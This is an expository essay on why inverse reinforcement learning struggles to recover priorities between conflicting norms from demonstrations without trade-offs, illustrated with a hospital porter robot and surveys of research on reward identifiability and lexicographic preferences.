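# Why norm priorities are hard to identify from ordinary demonstrations

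## Norms, priorities and learning from demonstrations

A norm priority determines which of two conflicting norms a person should follow. People apply such priorities all the time but rarely state them, as when an ambulance driver runs a red light or someone who sees smoke in a library shouts. A robot that works among people needs the same priorities, and programmers probably cannot write them all down in advance. The robot could instead watch people and infer from their behavior what matters more to them. This approach is based on inverse reinforcement learning, a technique from around 2000 that infers the rewards or costs that explain observed behavior.

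Suppose a robot has to learn the job of a hospital porter, who carries medicines from the pharmacy to patients' rooms under two norms. The privacy norm forbids entering a room during an examination, and each such entry counts as one violation. The punctuality norm requires the porter to deliver each medicine by its due time, and each late medicine counts as one violation. For a month the robot follows the porter and records every trip. The porter is called the demonstrator, and each recorded trip is called a demonstration. The robot knows both norms from the start and can recognize a violation of either, but it does not know the priority between them.

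### Norms and conflicts between them

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a given context, provided that enough people in the community follow it and enough of them demand that others follow it too. A norm can require, permit or forbid an action. The demand that others comply separates norms from habits. Many people put milk in their coffee without demanding that others do the same, but they do expect everyone to stand in line for the coffee.

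Assuming that the robot already has both norms sets aside the difficulty of learning them from observation. Malle and colleagues point out that when people comply with a prohibition, there is usually no behavior to see. A porter who stays away to respect someone's privacy looks the same as one who is elsewhere for another reason.

A norm conflict is a situation in which every available action breaks at least one norm. The porter stands outside a room with a medicine due in two minutes, and the examination inside will last another ten. Going in breaks the privacy norm and waiting breaks the punctuality norm. In the classic case, from Plato's *Republic*, Socrates asks whether one should return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has since lost his mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes this as a conflict between repaying debts and protecting people from harm,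 in which protection takes priority. The entry reserves the name "genuine moral dilemma" for conflicts in which neither requirement overrides the other. A robot that looks for the porter's priority therefore assumes that the porter's case is like Plato's, with one norm taking priority over the other.

Some conflicts arise within a single norm, so ranking norms against each other can't resolve them. If two medicines fall due at the same minute at opposite ends of the building, the punctuality norm conflicts with itself whether it ranks above or below privacy.

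When outcomes depend on chance, Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*, speaks of a conflict only if the probability of obeying all the norms together is zero. On that reading, the porter faces no conflict if there is even a 1% chance that the doctor finishes early, but the porter still has to decide which norm to risk violating. A useful account of priorities has to cover that decision too.

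### Weights and strict orders

A priority can take two forms. The first is a set of weights, which are numbers for how bad one violation of each norm is relative to violations of the others. If entering during an examination has weight 5 and delivering a medicine late has weight 1, the porter waits outside when waiting would make four medicines late and goes in when it would make six late. At exactly five, the two options are equally bad. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so weights of 50 and 10 would lead to the same choices.

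The other form is a strict order, in which no number of violations of a lower norm justifies one violation of a higher norm. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way. For example, if privacy ranks above timely medicine, the course of action with fewer privacy violations is better, and the number of late medicines matters only when the privacy violations are equal.

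Large weights can imitate a strict order as long as the quantities being weighed are bounded. If a porter never carries more than 20 medicines in a shift, a privacy weight of 21 produces the same decisions as "privacy always comes first". Engineers routinely use this method. *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018) gives the standard recipe, in which the weights are successive powers of one sufficiently large constant, with the highest power for the top-ranked objective. The weights needed depend on the problem, and *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026) works out which weights make a single weighted sum reproduce the strict order for one class of control problems.

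A weight stops imitating a strict order when the probability of a violation is small. Suppose the porter reaches a closed door with a one in a thousand chance that an examination is going on behind it. With a weight of 21, opening the door has an expected penalty of 0.021, far below the penalty for one late medicine, so the porter opens it. Under a strict order, the porter finds another way or waits, however many medicines are late. With a larger weight, the same difference appears at smaller probabilities.

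Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, trace this difference to one axiom of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. The continuity axiom requires that, for any good, middling and bad outcome, some lottery between the good and the bad one is exactly as attractive as the middling one. For someone with a strict safety priority, no such lottery exists when the bad outcome is unsafe, because any chance of that outcome makes the lottery worse than the middling one. Without the axiom, a single number per outcome is no longer enough to represent preferences. Hausner proved in 1954 that a list of numbers, compared in dictionary order, can represent them instead.

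The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection to treating human norms as a strict order, which goes back to the philosopher W. D. Ross. Preventing harm outranks keeping a promise in Plato's case, but it need not do so when the harm is mild and the promise very important, and most pairs of moral rules have no fixed ranking either. The objection is a good one, but it also applies to the simplest kind of weights, because a fixed weight per norm treats a late vitamin tablet and a late antibiotic as equally bad.

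The usual fix is to split a norm into more specific ones and weight them separately. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) takes a similar approach, giving more specific norms higher weights so that they prevail over general ones. The porter example keeps a single weight for each norm. This is simpler than the priorities in any real hospital, but a robot that can't find one ratio between weights is unlikely to find a dozen.

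### From priorities to behavior

An exact account of how priorities produce behavior helps in working out how behavior reveals priorities. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) give such an account in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, where they write each norm as a formula in linear temporal logic and attach a weight to it.

Linear temporal logic is ordinary logic with extra operators for time, such as G ("now and at every later step"), F ("now or at some later step"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). The privacy norm, for example, is written as G(examination → not enter), meaning "at every step, if an examination is going on, the porter does not enter".

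A formula of this kind is either true or false of a whole course of behavior. This is too coarse for handling conflicts between norms, because a porter who breaks the norm once and a porter who breaks it daily both make the formula false. The violation cost measures the degree of violation, based on the smallest set of time steps that would have to be removed from the record for the formula to be true of the rest. If the porter entered during an examination only at step 40, removing that step is enough, so the violation has size 1.

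Kasenberg and Scheutz also discount, so that a step cut at time t counts as γ^t, with γ a number slightly below 1. The total cost of a course of behavior is the weighted sum over all norms:

total cost = w₁ × (violation cost of norm 1) + w₂ × (violation cost of norm 2) + …

The exact wording of a formula affects how many violations are counted. The privacy norm uses "enter", so each entry counts as one violation. If it used "is inside" instead, every step the porter spent in the room would count as a violation, and a slow porter would look much worse than a fast one.

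The planner then searches for the behavior with the lowest expected total cost. It starts from a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, and the probability of every next state. At each step, the agent chooses a physical action and decides whether to keep or suspend each norm. Each norm has a small state machine that tracks its status. Suspending a norm freezes its machine for that step and adds the norm's weight to the total cost. The planner joins these machines to the model of the world and solves the combined problem by value iteration, a standard procedure that repeatedly improves its estimate of the cost from each state until the estimates settle.

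Kasenberg and Scheutz tried this on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with four weighted norms: keeping the rooms clean (1), not interrupting people who are talking (5), not getting damaged (200), and not letting humans get injured (40,000). In one scenario, the robot meets a puddle that would damage it if vacuumed but evaporates in three steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801, or about 2.97, and the penalty for vacuuming is 200, so the robot waits.

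In another scenario, there is broken glass on the floor and the robot cannot warn the human, who walks in with probability 0.125 per step. Ignoring the glass for even one step carries an expected penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up despite the damage.

In the last scenario, the robot can warn the human, who may be on the phone. It interrupts the call and then leaves the glass on the floor forever, because the total penalty is 103.96, less than the alternative's 200. Nearly all of the 103.96 comes from the glass, since a permanently dirty floor adds 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. With the same weights but γ = 0.999 instead of 0.99, that sum would be 1,000, and the robot would vacuum up the glass. The discount factor therefore helps determine which norm takes priority in long-running conflicts. Kasenberg and Scheutz call discounting future wrongs debatable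 and mention a fixed time horizon as one alternative. The porter example doesn't need discounting because a shift ends. The penalty for a shift is the privacy weight times the number of entries plus the punctuality weight times the number of late medicines.

The planner's running time also grows exponentially with the number of norms, and strict orders were left for future work. Its main advantage is that people can read the norms. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) builds on explicit rules of this kind to let an agent answer "why" questions about its own violations. But someone has to supply the weights. The researchers chose the values 1, 5, 200 and 40,000, and a hospital has no such list. Kasenberg adds that people may have too many norms to program by hand, and that norms differ between cultures and change over time. These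 are reasons to learn norms from behavior, along with the preferences between them, which the learner will need in any future conflict.

### From behavior back to priorities

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the planner's reasoning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function, which scores outcomes, from observed, optimal behavior. (A cost is a negative reward.) In outline, many methods guess the rewards, compute how someone with those rewards would behave, and adjust the guess until the computed behavior matches the recordings as closely as possible. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) applies the same idea to the weights of norms.

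Inverse reinforcement learning works at scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how researchers used it on 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on these estimates improved global route quality by 16–24%.

Learning rewards is more attractive than plain imitation because rewards carry over to situations that are not in the recordings. A robot that imitates the porter can only repeat what the porter did in similar circumstances, while a robot with the right weights could work out what to do at a door the porter never faced.

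Several reward functions usually fit the same behavior. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) describes a learner that assigns a probability to each candidate reward function, rather than choosing one, and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. The prior is the probability that the learner gives a candidate before seeing any data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed behavior if that candidate were true. The posterior is the candidate's probability after the data. Using Bayes' theorem, the learner computes the posteriors by multiplying each candidate's prior by its likelihood, then rescaling the products so that they add up to 1.

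This example uses invented numbers. The robot considers only two candidates, that the porter puts privacy first or puts punctuality first, and gives each a prior of 50%. One morning it sees the porter wait outside an examination until a medicine is late. Suppose a porter who puts privacy first would do this 90% of the time in this situation, and one who puts punctuality first only 20% of the time, perhaps from absent-mindedness. Multiplying these probabilities by the priors gives 0.45 and 0.10, so the posterior for "privacy first" is 0.45 / 0.55, or about 82%. A second morning like this would raise it to about 95%.

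This calculation depends heavily on the 90% and the 20%, which come from an assumption about how people act on their priorities, including the mistakes they make, rather than from the recordings. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator chooses better actions exponentially more often than worse ones, which is known as Boltzmann rationality.

The robot has two norms, a prior, a rule for updating the prior and a month of recordings. On its first day alone, it arrives with medicine due in two minutes at the door of a room where a doctor is examining a patient. Can it determine from the recordings whether to go in or wait?

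## Why behavior without conflict leaves priorities undetermined

If the porter was able to keep both norms on every trip that month without giving anything up, the recordings contain no information about which norm comes first, and another year of such trips would add none. A few trips on which the porter had to break one norm to keep the other would provide some.

### The argument

Suppose the porter has three medicines to deliver, and an examination is going on in the first room. The porter can go in anyway, wait at the door until the other two medicines are late, or deliver those two first and come back. Let p be the weight of one entry during an examination and q the weight of one late medicine.

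| Course of action | Entries | Late medicines | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go in | 1 | 0 | p |
| Wait at the door | 0 | 2 | 2q |
| Deliver the other two first | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Changing the order of the round costs nothing, whatever p and q are. The same reasoning works when some violation is unavoidable, as long as no alternative does better on either norm. Let vᵢ(a) be the number of times that option a violates norm i. If an option a* has vᵢ(a*) ≤ vᵢ(a) for every norm i and every alternative a, then for any weights wᵢ of zero or more,

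Σ wᵢ vᵢ(a*) ≤ Σ wᵢ vᵢ(a).

Each term on the left is no larger than the matching term on the right, so the left sum is no larger than the right sum. We call such an option dominant. It is also best under every strict order of the norms, because it does at least as well as every alternative on each norm.

The argument also requires the porter to be perfectly rational, meaning that the porter always chooses an option with the lowest total penalty. A porter who would walk in on twenty patients to prevent one late tablet and a porter who would never open the door then both change the order of the round, so nobody watching this trip could tell them apart.

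In Bayesian terms, the likelihood is flat, meaning that the recorded trip has the same probability c under every candidate priority. With an even prior, the posterior for "privacy first" is 0.5c / (0.5c + 0.5c), which is still 50%. After a thousand such trips, c¹⁰⁰⁰ replaces c and cancels in the same way. A robot that started at 70% also stays at 70%, however many trips of this kind it observes.

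The porter may pick at random between two equally good corridors, but the likelihood stays flat as long as that choice has nothing to do with privacy or punctuality. A porter who gave privacy a weight of exactly zero would be indifferent between going in and changing the order, and would presumably go in now and then. A month of perfect compliance is therefore some evidence that the porter cares about each norm, though it doesn't show how much. This all assumes that the porter makes no mistakes, since the likelihood is not flat for a noisy demonstrator.

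Even a norm conflict can be uninformative. If the medicine is already late when the porter reaches the door, every action breaks the punctuality norm, so the situation counts as a conflict. But going in would break the other norm without making the delivery on time, so a porter would wait whatever their priorities. To learn those priorities, the robot needs to see a trade-off, where fewer violations of one norm mean more violations of another.

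AIhub's *ijcai2025 distinguished paper combining morl with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) describes a framework for building norm-following agents in which each norm is a separate learning objective. The framework's developers proved that when the norms do not conflict, an agent that learns optimal behavior minimizes violations over time. This is reassuring for anyone who wants a compliant agent, but it also means that an agent's record may not reveal its priorities, because agents with different priorities can all end up with no violations.

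### What a trade-off adds

Suppose the month did include two trade-offs. On one trip, waiting outside an examination would have made three medicines late, and the porter went in. For a rational porter, this implies p ≤ 3q, so privacy weighs at most 3 times as much as punctuality. On another trip, waiting would have made one medicine late, and the porter waited, so p ≥ q. The ratio p/q therefore lies between 1 and 3.

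These two choices settle what the robot should do on its first day alone. It is at the door with one medicine about to be late, and waiting is at least as good as going in for every ratio between 1 and 3. If four medicines were at stake, it should go in. With two at stake, the choices wouldn't determine whether it should wait or go in.

Inside the interval, the robot's beliefs about how likely one ratio is relative to another don't change. If it started out treating all ratios from 0 to 10 as equally likely, it now treats all ratios from 1 to 3 as equally likely. If it started out with three quarters of its belief in that range below 2, it still does. Seeing the porter wait a hundred more times with one medicine at stake changes nothing, because the robot already knows what that choice implies. A case with two medicines at stake would cut the interval in half, and a choice between two entries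 and five late medicines would test a ratio of 2.5.

The true weights of Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum-cleaning robot are public, so we can check how loose such bounds are. An observer who sees the robot wait beside the puddle can conclude only that avoiding damage weighs at least 2.97 times as much as cleaning, while the true ratio is 200. In the telephone scenario, the robot leaves the floor permanently dirty to avoid damage, which raises the lower bound to 100.

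An observer can infer priorities from a trade-off only if they know what the demonstrator was trading, so that second bound depends on knowing the robot's discount factor of 0.99. An observer who assumed 0.999 would wrongly conclude that damage weighs at least 1,000 times as much as cleaning.

### Comparing norms through a third cost

Porters care about how far they have to walk as well as about the two norms, which the argument so far has wrongly ignored. How much farther a porter will walk to follow each norm can serve as a common measure for comparing them, even if the norms never conflict.

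Suppose the porter takes a 400-meter detour one day to avoid entering a room during an examination, and all the medicines still arrive on time. On another day, the porter refuses a 150-meter detour that would have kept one medicine on time. The norms didn't conflict on either day, since the porter could have kept both by walking. But the first choice shows that an entry is at least as bad as 400 meters of walking, and the second shows that a late medicine is at most as bad as 150 meters. An entry is therefore at least 400/150, or about 2.67, times as bad as a late medicine. Together with the two trade-offs, this narrows the ratio to between 2.67 and 3, so the robot can now infer that it should wait when two medicines are at stake.

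The objection is correct, so the argument has to change. A dominant option must be at least as good as the alternatives on everything the demonstrator cares about, not just the norms. The 400-meter detour was best for both norms but worst for the porter's feet, so it was not dominant. Behavior without conflict is uninformative when keeping the norms requires no sacrifice of anything else the demonstrator cares about, or when that sacrifice is the same under every option.

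The correction is of limited help. To show that privacy outweighs punctuality, the robot also needs an upper limit on the weight of a late medicine, which it can get only if the porter let a medicine be late when a longer walk would have prevented it. A porter who always complies, even when that takes long detours, provides only lower limits and so leaves the ratio undetermined. If a more conscientious porter takes both detours, for example, the robot can infer only that an entry is at least as bad as walking 400 meters and a late medicine at least as bad as walking 150. An entry could then weigh 400 meters and a late medicine 4,000, a ratio of 0.1, or an entry could weigh 4,000 and a late medicine 150, a ratio of about 27.

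The figure of 2.67 also depends on using a single additive scale, on which each meter adds the same burden. If the burden of a walk grew with the square root of its length, the same two choices would give a ratio of at least 1.63. The ranking depends less on the choice of scale, because the ratio stays above 1 on any scale where longer walks are worse.

But the robot must also know how burdensome the porter's options were that day. If the porter had a sore foot when refusing the detour, and each meter hurt three times as much as usual, then the refusal shows only that a late medicine is at most as bad as 450 ordinary meters. The lower bound falls to 0.89, and the robot can no longer infer the ranking. If the porter didn't know about the other corridor, the robot learns nothing from the porter's not using it.

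The method fails altogether if norms and convenience don't share a scale. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions*, Kasenberg and colleagues give every rule a weight and a priority level. Rules on the same level trade off by weight, but a higher level always takes precedence over a lower one. If the porter places privacy and punctuality on one level and walking on the level below, the porter will walk any distance for either norm, so the robot never sees a refusal. The ratio between the two norms' weights still matters, but the robot can learn it only from a direct trade-off between them.

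### Inverse norm conflict resolution

Inverse norm conflict resolution, Kasenberg and Scheutz's algorithm for fitting weights to behavior, is the closest existing method to what the porter's robot needs. Its inputs are a model of the environment, a set of recorded trajectories, and norms already written as temporal logic formulas. Kasenberg outlines how it derives the weights from these inputs.

The algorithm works in the planner's combined model, which tracks each norm's status. This matters because a norm may depend on earlier events. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tested a simulated caregiver that should give care only if the patient's most recent signal was consent. They recorded 30 trajectories of 30 steps per trial and ran a standard inverse reinforcement learning program that saw only the current state. In each of 500 trials,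 the resulting agent did the wrong thing in 30% to 70% of steps because it could not remember the last signal. Designers could add the last signal to the state description, but they would have to know the norm to know what to add, as the researchers point out.

In the combined model, the recordings become an observed policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The algorithm then takes a candidate set of weights, computes the policy that minimizes violation costs under those weights, and measures how far the two policies differ. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy. In its usual form, for one state, it is

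D = Σ π_obs(a) × log(π_obs(a) / π_w(a)),

where π_obs(a) is the observed probability of action a, π_w(a) is its probability under the candidate weights, and the sum runs over all actions. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they come apart. If the porter waits 90% of the time at a certain kind of door, a candidate policy that also waits 90% of the time scores 0, and one that waits 20% of the time scores about 1.15.

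Finally, the algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the divergence. It uses gradient descent, which moves the weights in the direction that reduces the divergence fastest, and fixed-point iteration, which uses each result as the next starting point until the result stops changing. The output is a set of weights whose best policy approximates the demonstrator's behavior.

This procedure cannot learn the weights from conflict-free data. If the optimal policy is the same for every set of positive weights, the divergence is the same too, so its slope is zero in every direction and the weights stay where they started. A program that starts with equal weights therefore returns equal weights, which can be mistaken for a finding that the porter cares equally about privacy and punctuality. Softening the optimal policy so that it sometimes takes worse actions would create a slope, but only by replacing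 the perfect porter with a noisy one.

Other ways of choosing among equally good answers have the same weakness. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) warns that a solver may return a degenerate reward depending on its objective or tie-breaking rule. The paper proposes extra constraints and selects the reward that most favors the demonstrators over a baseline policy assumed to be much worse.

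That is a sensible way to get rid of useless rewards, but it can produce a priority that the demonstrations don't support. Suppose the baseline is a clumsy porter who enters during ten examinations and delivers two medicines late, while the real porter does neither. The gap in reward between them is 10p + 2q, where p is the weight on privacy and q is the weight on punctuality. If the two weights must add up to 1, the gap is largest when privacy gets all the weight. The same recordings of the real porter would have yielded the opposite priority if the clumsy porter had been slow instead of intrusive.

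Demonstrations can leave priorities undetermined even when a learner's measured uncertainty is zero. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives an example with an earlier algorithm by Cakmak and Lopes, which selects demonstrations to reduce a learner's uncertainty. The selected demonstrations brought the measured uncertainty to zero but provided no evidence about the relative rewards of two kinds of states, which is the kind of evidence needed to determine norm priorities.

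### When the ambiguity is harmless

The porter's case is a small example of a problem as old as inverse reinforcement learning. In 2000, Ng and Russell showed exactly which rewards make a given policy optimal. In every state, following the policy must be worth at least as much as taking any other action once and then returning to the policy. When rewards are weighted sums of known features, as in the porter example, each comparison becomes a linear inequality on the weights, and many different weights usually satisfy all the inequalities.

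Rewards of zero everywhere can explain any demonstration, because an agent with those rewards has no reason to prefer one behavior over another and might act just as the demonstrator did. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses this to show that no algorithm can be guaranteed to recognize an indifferent agent without misjudging some agent that does have preferences. The paper mainly studies how observing the same agent in chosen environments can narrow the possibilities.

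*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) demonstrates the problem numerically. The learner had complete knowledge of the optimal policy and the environment, which ruled out statistical error. It still learned the wrong reward, although that reward led to almost the same policy as the true one.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) turns such observations into a general theory. It treats a data source as a function that takes a reward function and returns the data an observer would see with unlimited observation. If two reward functions produce the same data, an observer cannot distinguish them using that source. The reward is then partially identifiable, which means that the data rule out some candidates but leave more than one possible.

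Knowing all the optimal actions in every state determines the reward only up to changes that keep the same actions optimal. A Boltzmann-rational policy with a known reliability parameter narrows the reward down further, because it also shows how much better one action is than another. Even then, behavior stays the same if one adds a bonus for arriving in a state and takes it back on leaving (potential shaping), or shifts reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same.

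A robot that is given the two norms and only has to learn their weights can rule out most of these possibilities, such as a bonus for reaching the third floor. But demonstrations in which the norms never conflict still don't determine a unique set of weights.

Whether that matters depends on what the robot will do with the answer. Skalse and colleagues describe the intended use as a second function g, such as computing the best policy in a certain environment. The ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards that give the same data also give the same result:

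f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

A robot that takes over the porter's trips in the same wards, where it can always keep both norms, meets this condition. Any positive weights will do, so looking for the right ones would waste effort. Once the robot knows that the ratio lies between 1 and 3, the remaining ambiguity doesn't change the right choice when one entry conflicts with one late medicine, or with three or more. The choice depends on where in the interval the ratio lies only when there are two late medicines.

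Undetermined priorities become a problem when the surroundings change. If a hospital cuts its staff or moves to a building with slower elevators, a routine round can become a series of dilemmas. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards may depend on the state that follows an action, a very broad class of data sources leaves the action's average reward completely open wherever its consequences have different probabilities in the new environment. This theorem doesn't apply to the porter's robot, because its norms are fixed, but the robot can still learn little from conflict-free recordings about what to do in a ward full of conflicts.

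Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that a yes-or-no test of harmlessness is too crude, since a wrong reward may do a little damage or a lot. They propose computing each possible decision's worst-case loss across the rewards that fit the data, and choosing the decision for which that loss is smallest.

In their illustration, a person called Alice values three kinds of objects on a road, and a learner has to estimate how strongly she prefers one way of driving to another. The true strength is 0.39. A total of six demonstrations and comparisons narrowed the estimate only to between -0.62 and 1.02, which left open even which way of driving Alice preferred. The method reports the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. A method that picks an arbitrary reward from those that fit the data could be wrong by up to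 1.64.

When a robot has only conflict-free recordings, this kind of caution leads to different choices depending on which weight is fixed at 1, even though the robot is equally ignorant either way. Suppose three medicines are at stake. If the weight of a late medicine is fixed at 1 and the privacy weight is left open, waiting wastes at most 3 while going in could waste any amount, so the cautious choice is to wait. If the weight of an entry is fixed at 1 and the punctuality weight is left open, going in wastes at most 1 while waiting could waste any amount, so the cautious choice is to go in. Lazzati and Metelli keep all rewards between 0 and 1, which limits the possible waste. But if both of the porter's weights lie in that range, the rule recommends going in whenever more than one medicine is at stake, which amounts to assuming that the norms are equally important.

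### Strict orders and heavy weights

Trade-offs narrow the range of possible ratios between two weights, but they cannot establish that the porter follows a strict order. Suppose the porter always waits, and no recorded conflict sets more than 10 late medicines against one entry. These choices all fit "privacy always comes first", but they also fit "privacy weighs 11 times as much as punctuality", or any larger weight. The strict order and the 11-times weight predict different choices only when at least 12 medicines would be late, which never happens in the recordings.

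More recordings raise the minimum weight that fits the porter's behavior, but they don't rule out every finite weight. If the porter waits with 50 medicines at stake, a weight of 51 fits. Small risks can raise the minimum much further. A porter who accepts one late medicine to avoid a one in a thousand chance of walking in on an examination must treat walking in as at least 1,000 times as bad as a late medicine. Refusing a one in a million chance would only raise that minimum to a million.

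A porter who deliberately enters even once to keep medicines from being late refutes "privacy always comes first", but no number of refusals to enter can prove it. Suppose a robot gives this strict order a prior of 50% and spreads the other 50% evenly over ratios from 0 to 100. Seeing the porter wait with 10 medicines at stake eliminates the ratios below 10, which raises the strict order to 0.5 / 0.95, or about 53%. If the porter waits with 100 medicines at stake, the strict order reaches 100%, but only because the robot's prior excluded ratios above 100.

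The distinction is harmless, in exactly the sense of Skalse and colleagues, for a robot that will only face conflicts of the recorded size. It matters when a larger conflict arises, such as when the elevators fail and 40 medicines are waiting downstairs.

A strict order that tolerates small differences can produce preferences that no fixed weights can reproduce. Suppose the porter's supervisor judges whole shifts, and puts privacy first but ignores a difference of one entry. Shift A has no entries and four late medicines, shift B has one entry and two late medicines, and shift C has two entries and no late medicines. The supervisor prefers B to A and C to B, because in each pair the entries differ by only one and the preferred shift has fewer late medicines. But C has two more entries than A, so the supervisor prefers A to C. Fixed weights can't reproduce this cycle because they give each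 shift a single total score, and B would have to score higher than A, C higher than B, and A higher than C.

Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, built a learning method on this tolerant kind of order. Their data are comparisons, in which someone prefers one alternative to another, and their model explains each comparison with several reward functions in order of priority. Alternative A counts as significantly better than B on objective i with probability

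1 / (1 + exp(-αᵢ × (rᵢ(A) - rᵢ(B) - εᵢ))).

A's advantage is more likely than not to count only if it exceeds the tolerance εᵢ, and αᵢ determines how consistently the person judges. The second objective matters only if the first shows no significant difference in either direction. The method searches for the reward functions and tolerances that make the observed comparisons most probable. This search also finds the order of the objectives, because swapping two reward functions gives a different candidate.

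The researchers first tried this on simulated cancer treatment. The simulated clinicians wanted to keep a patient's average white blood cell count above five and, subject to that, to make the tumor as small as possible. Chemotherapy lowers both, so the two objectives conflict. The clinicians followed the best policy half the time and otherwise acted at random. The researchers generated 1,000 20-step courses of treatment, and an expert with the true priorities, who also made some errors, compared 1,000 pairs of these courses.

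On new pairs, the ordered model predicted the expert's preference 92.4% of the time. T-REX, a method that learns a single reward function from the same comparisons, reached 89.1%. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which used the clinicians' behavior instead of the comparisons, reached 88.1%. The researchers then trained a treatment policy on each learned reward. By the expert's criteria, the ordered model's policy was better than the clinicians' own treatment in 71.5% of comparisons. The figure was about 66% for each of the other two policies and 75.1% for the best possible policy. In direct comparisons, the ordered model's policy beat the T-REX policy 69% of the time, but the error margin was 15 percentage points over five repetitions, so its lead is less certain than it looks from the averages.

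The second experiment used real decisions about who received donated livers in the United States, covering 4,070 patients on the 2019 waiting list and 3,942 available organs. Hüyük and colleagues counted each transplant as a preference for the recipient over the other patients waiting, which produced about 2.45 million comparisons. They described each patient by need, based on how long the patient would survive without a transplant, and by benefit, the number of days a transplant would add to their life.

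Under T-REX, one day of need always offset about 1.6 days of benefit. The ordered model put need first, with a tolerance of about 65 days. Benefit could still affect the decision when two patients' need differed by less than that, but no difference in benefit could make up for a larger gap. This matches the American system, which offers organs according to how sick patients are and then lets clinicians decline an offer and wait for an organ that suits their patient better.

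The allocation system may not follow a strict order. The researchers compared a model with one constant exchange rate to a model with a threshold, but they might have found an equally good fit with a model whose exchange rate rises steeply and stays finite. In additional simulations, they generated preferences from a single reward function with no priority order, and the ordered model still predicted best, though by a smaller margin. Because the ordered model includes the single-reward model as a special case, a better fit is not enough to show that the underlying priorities are strict.

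## How often ordinary data contain norm conflicts

The porter's robot could learn most of what it needed to know from two trade-offs in a month, but that number was invented. A real month might include none or fifty. Conflicts can be missing from the data because people can follow every norm in most situations, because they plan ahead to avoid situations where they can't, or because whoever collects the demonstrations discards the bad ones. Even when conflicts appear, their features may vary together so closely that a learner can't tell which feature the demonstrator was responding to.

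### Conflicts that never arise

The porter faces a conflict only when three conditions hold at once. Suppose an examination is going on in the room on one trip in five, the medicine is nearly due on one trip in five, and half the time the porter has nothing else to deliver in the meantime. If these are independent, a conflict occurs on 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 2% of trips, or 8 out of 400 trips in a month. Conflicts will be more common if busy mornings bring both more examinations and more urgent medicines.

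The porter can avoid most of these eight conflicts by checking the examination schedule before leaving the pharmacy and planning which rooms to visit first. If this prevents three quarters of them, two are left. The three quarters is a guess, but people often plan ahead to avoid conflicts, for example by leaving home early so that they won't have to choose between speeding and being late.

The effort a person spends planning to avoid a conflict doesn't show which norm comes first, although effort can reveal how much a person cares about something, as the porter's detours did. In a conflict between one entry and one late medicine, a porter with a privacy weight of 5 and a punctuality weight of 1 would wait and incur a penalty of 1. A porter with the opposite weights would go in and incur the same penalty. Avoiding the conflict is worth the same to both, so they would put the same effort into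 planning.

The remaining conflicts are also unusual. They are the ones nobody foresaw, such as those caused by an emergency examination, and the porter has little time to think about them. A robot that learns only from these cases may learn how the porter reacts under pressure rather than what the porter would choose after some thought.

### Demonstrations selected for good behavior

Suppose that, before giving the recordings to the robot, the hospital deletes every trip on which the porter broke a norm. This removes every trip with a norm conflict, because in a conflict the porter can't avoid breaking a norm.

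A partial filter can be worse, because it leaves a biased sample. The porter's two trade-offs showed that an entry is between 1 and 3 times as bad as a late medicine. If the hospital deletes only the trips with privacy violations, the robot never sees the porter go in to keep three medicines from being late, so it learns only that the ratio is at least 1. That also fits a porter who would never go in. If the hospital deletes only the trips with late deliveries, the robot learns only that the ratio is at most 3, which also fits a porter who doesn't care about privacy at all.

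Robotics researchers filter their data this way. In the position paper *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) point out that public robot datasets consist almost entirely of successes, because developers keep expert demonstrations for robots to imitate and discard the rest. They test how this affects reward models, programs that score a robot's behavior from video and a written description of the task.

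The researchers took 723 tasks, each with two to six recorded attempts, from RoboArena, a benchmark in which people at several sites run robots and rate the results. They checked how often three reward models ranked a pair of attempts in the same order as the human evaluator. Random guessing would match the evaluator half the time. The models agreed with the evaluator on 72–77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, in the low to mid 60s for pouring and for turning objects around, and on 52–62% for using tools.

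In a separate test, the researchers' own robot had to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The robot knocked the lid into the bowl, and all three models still gave it high rewards.

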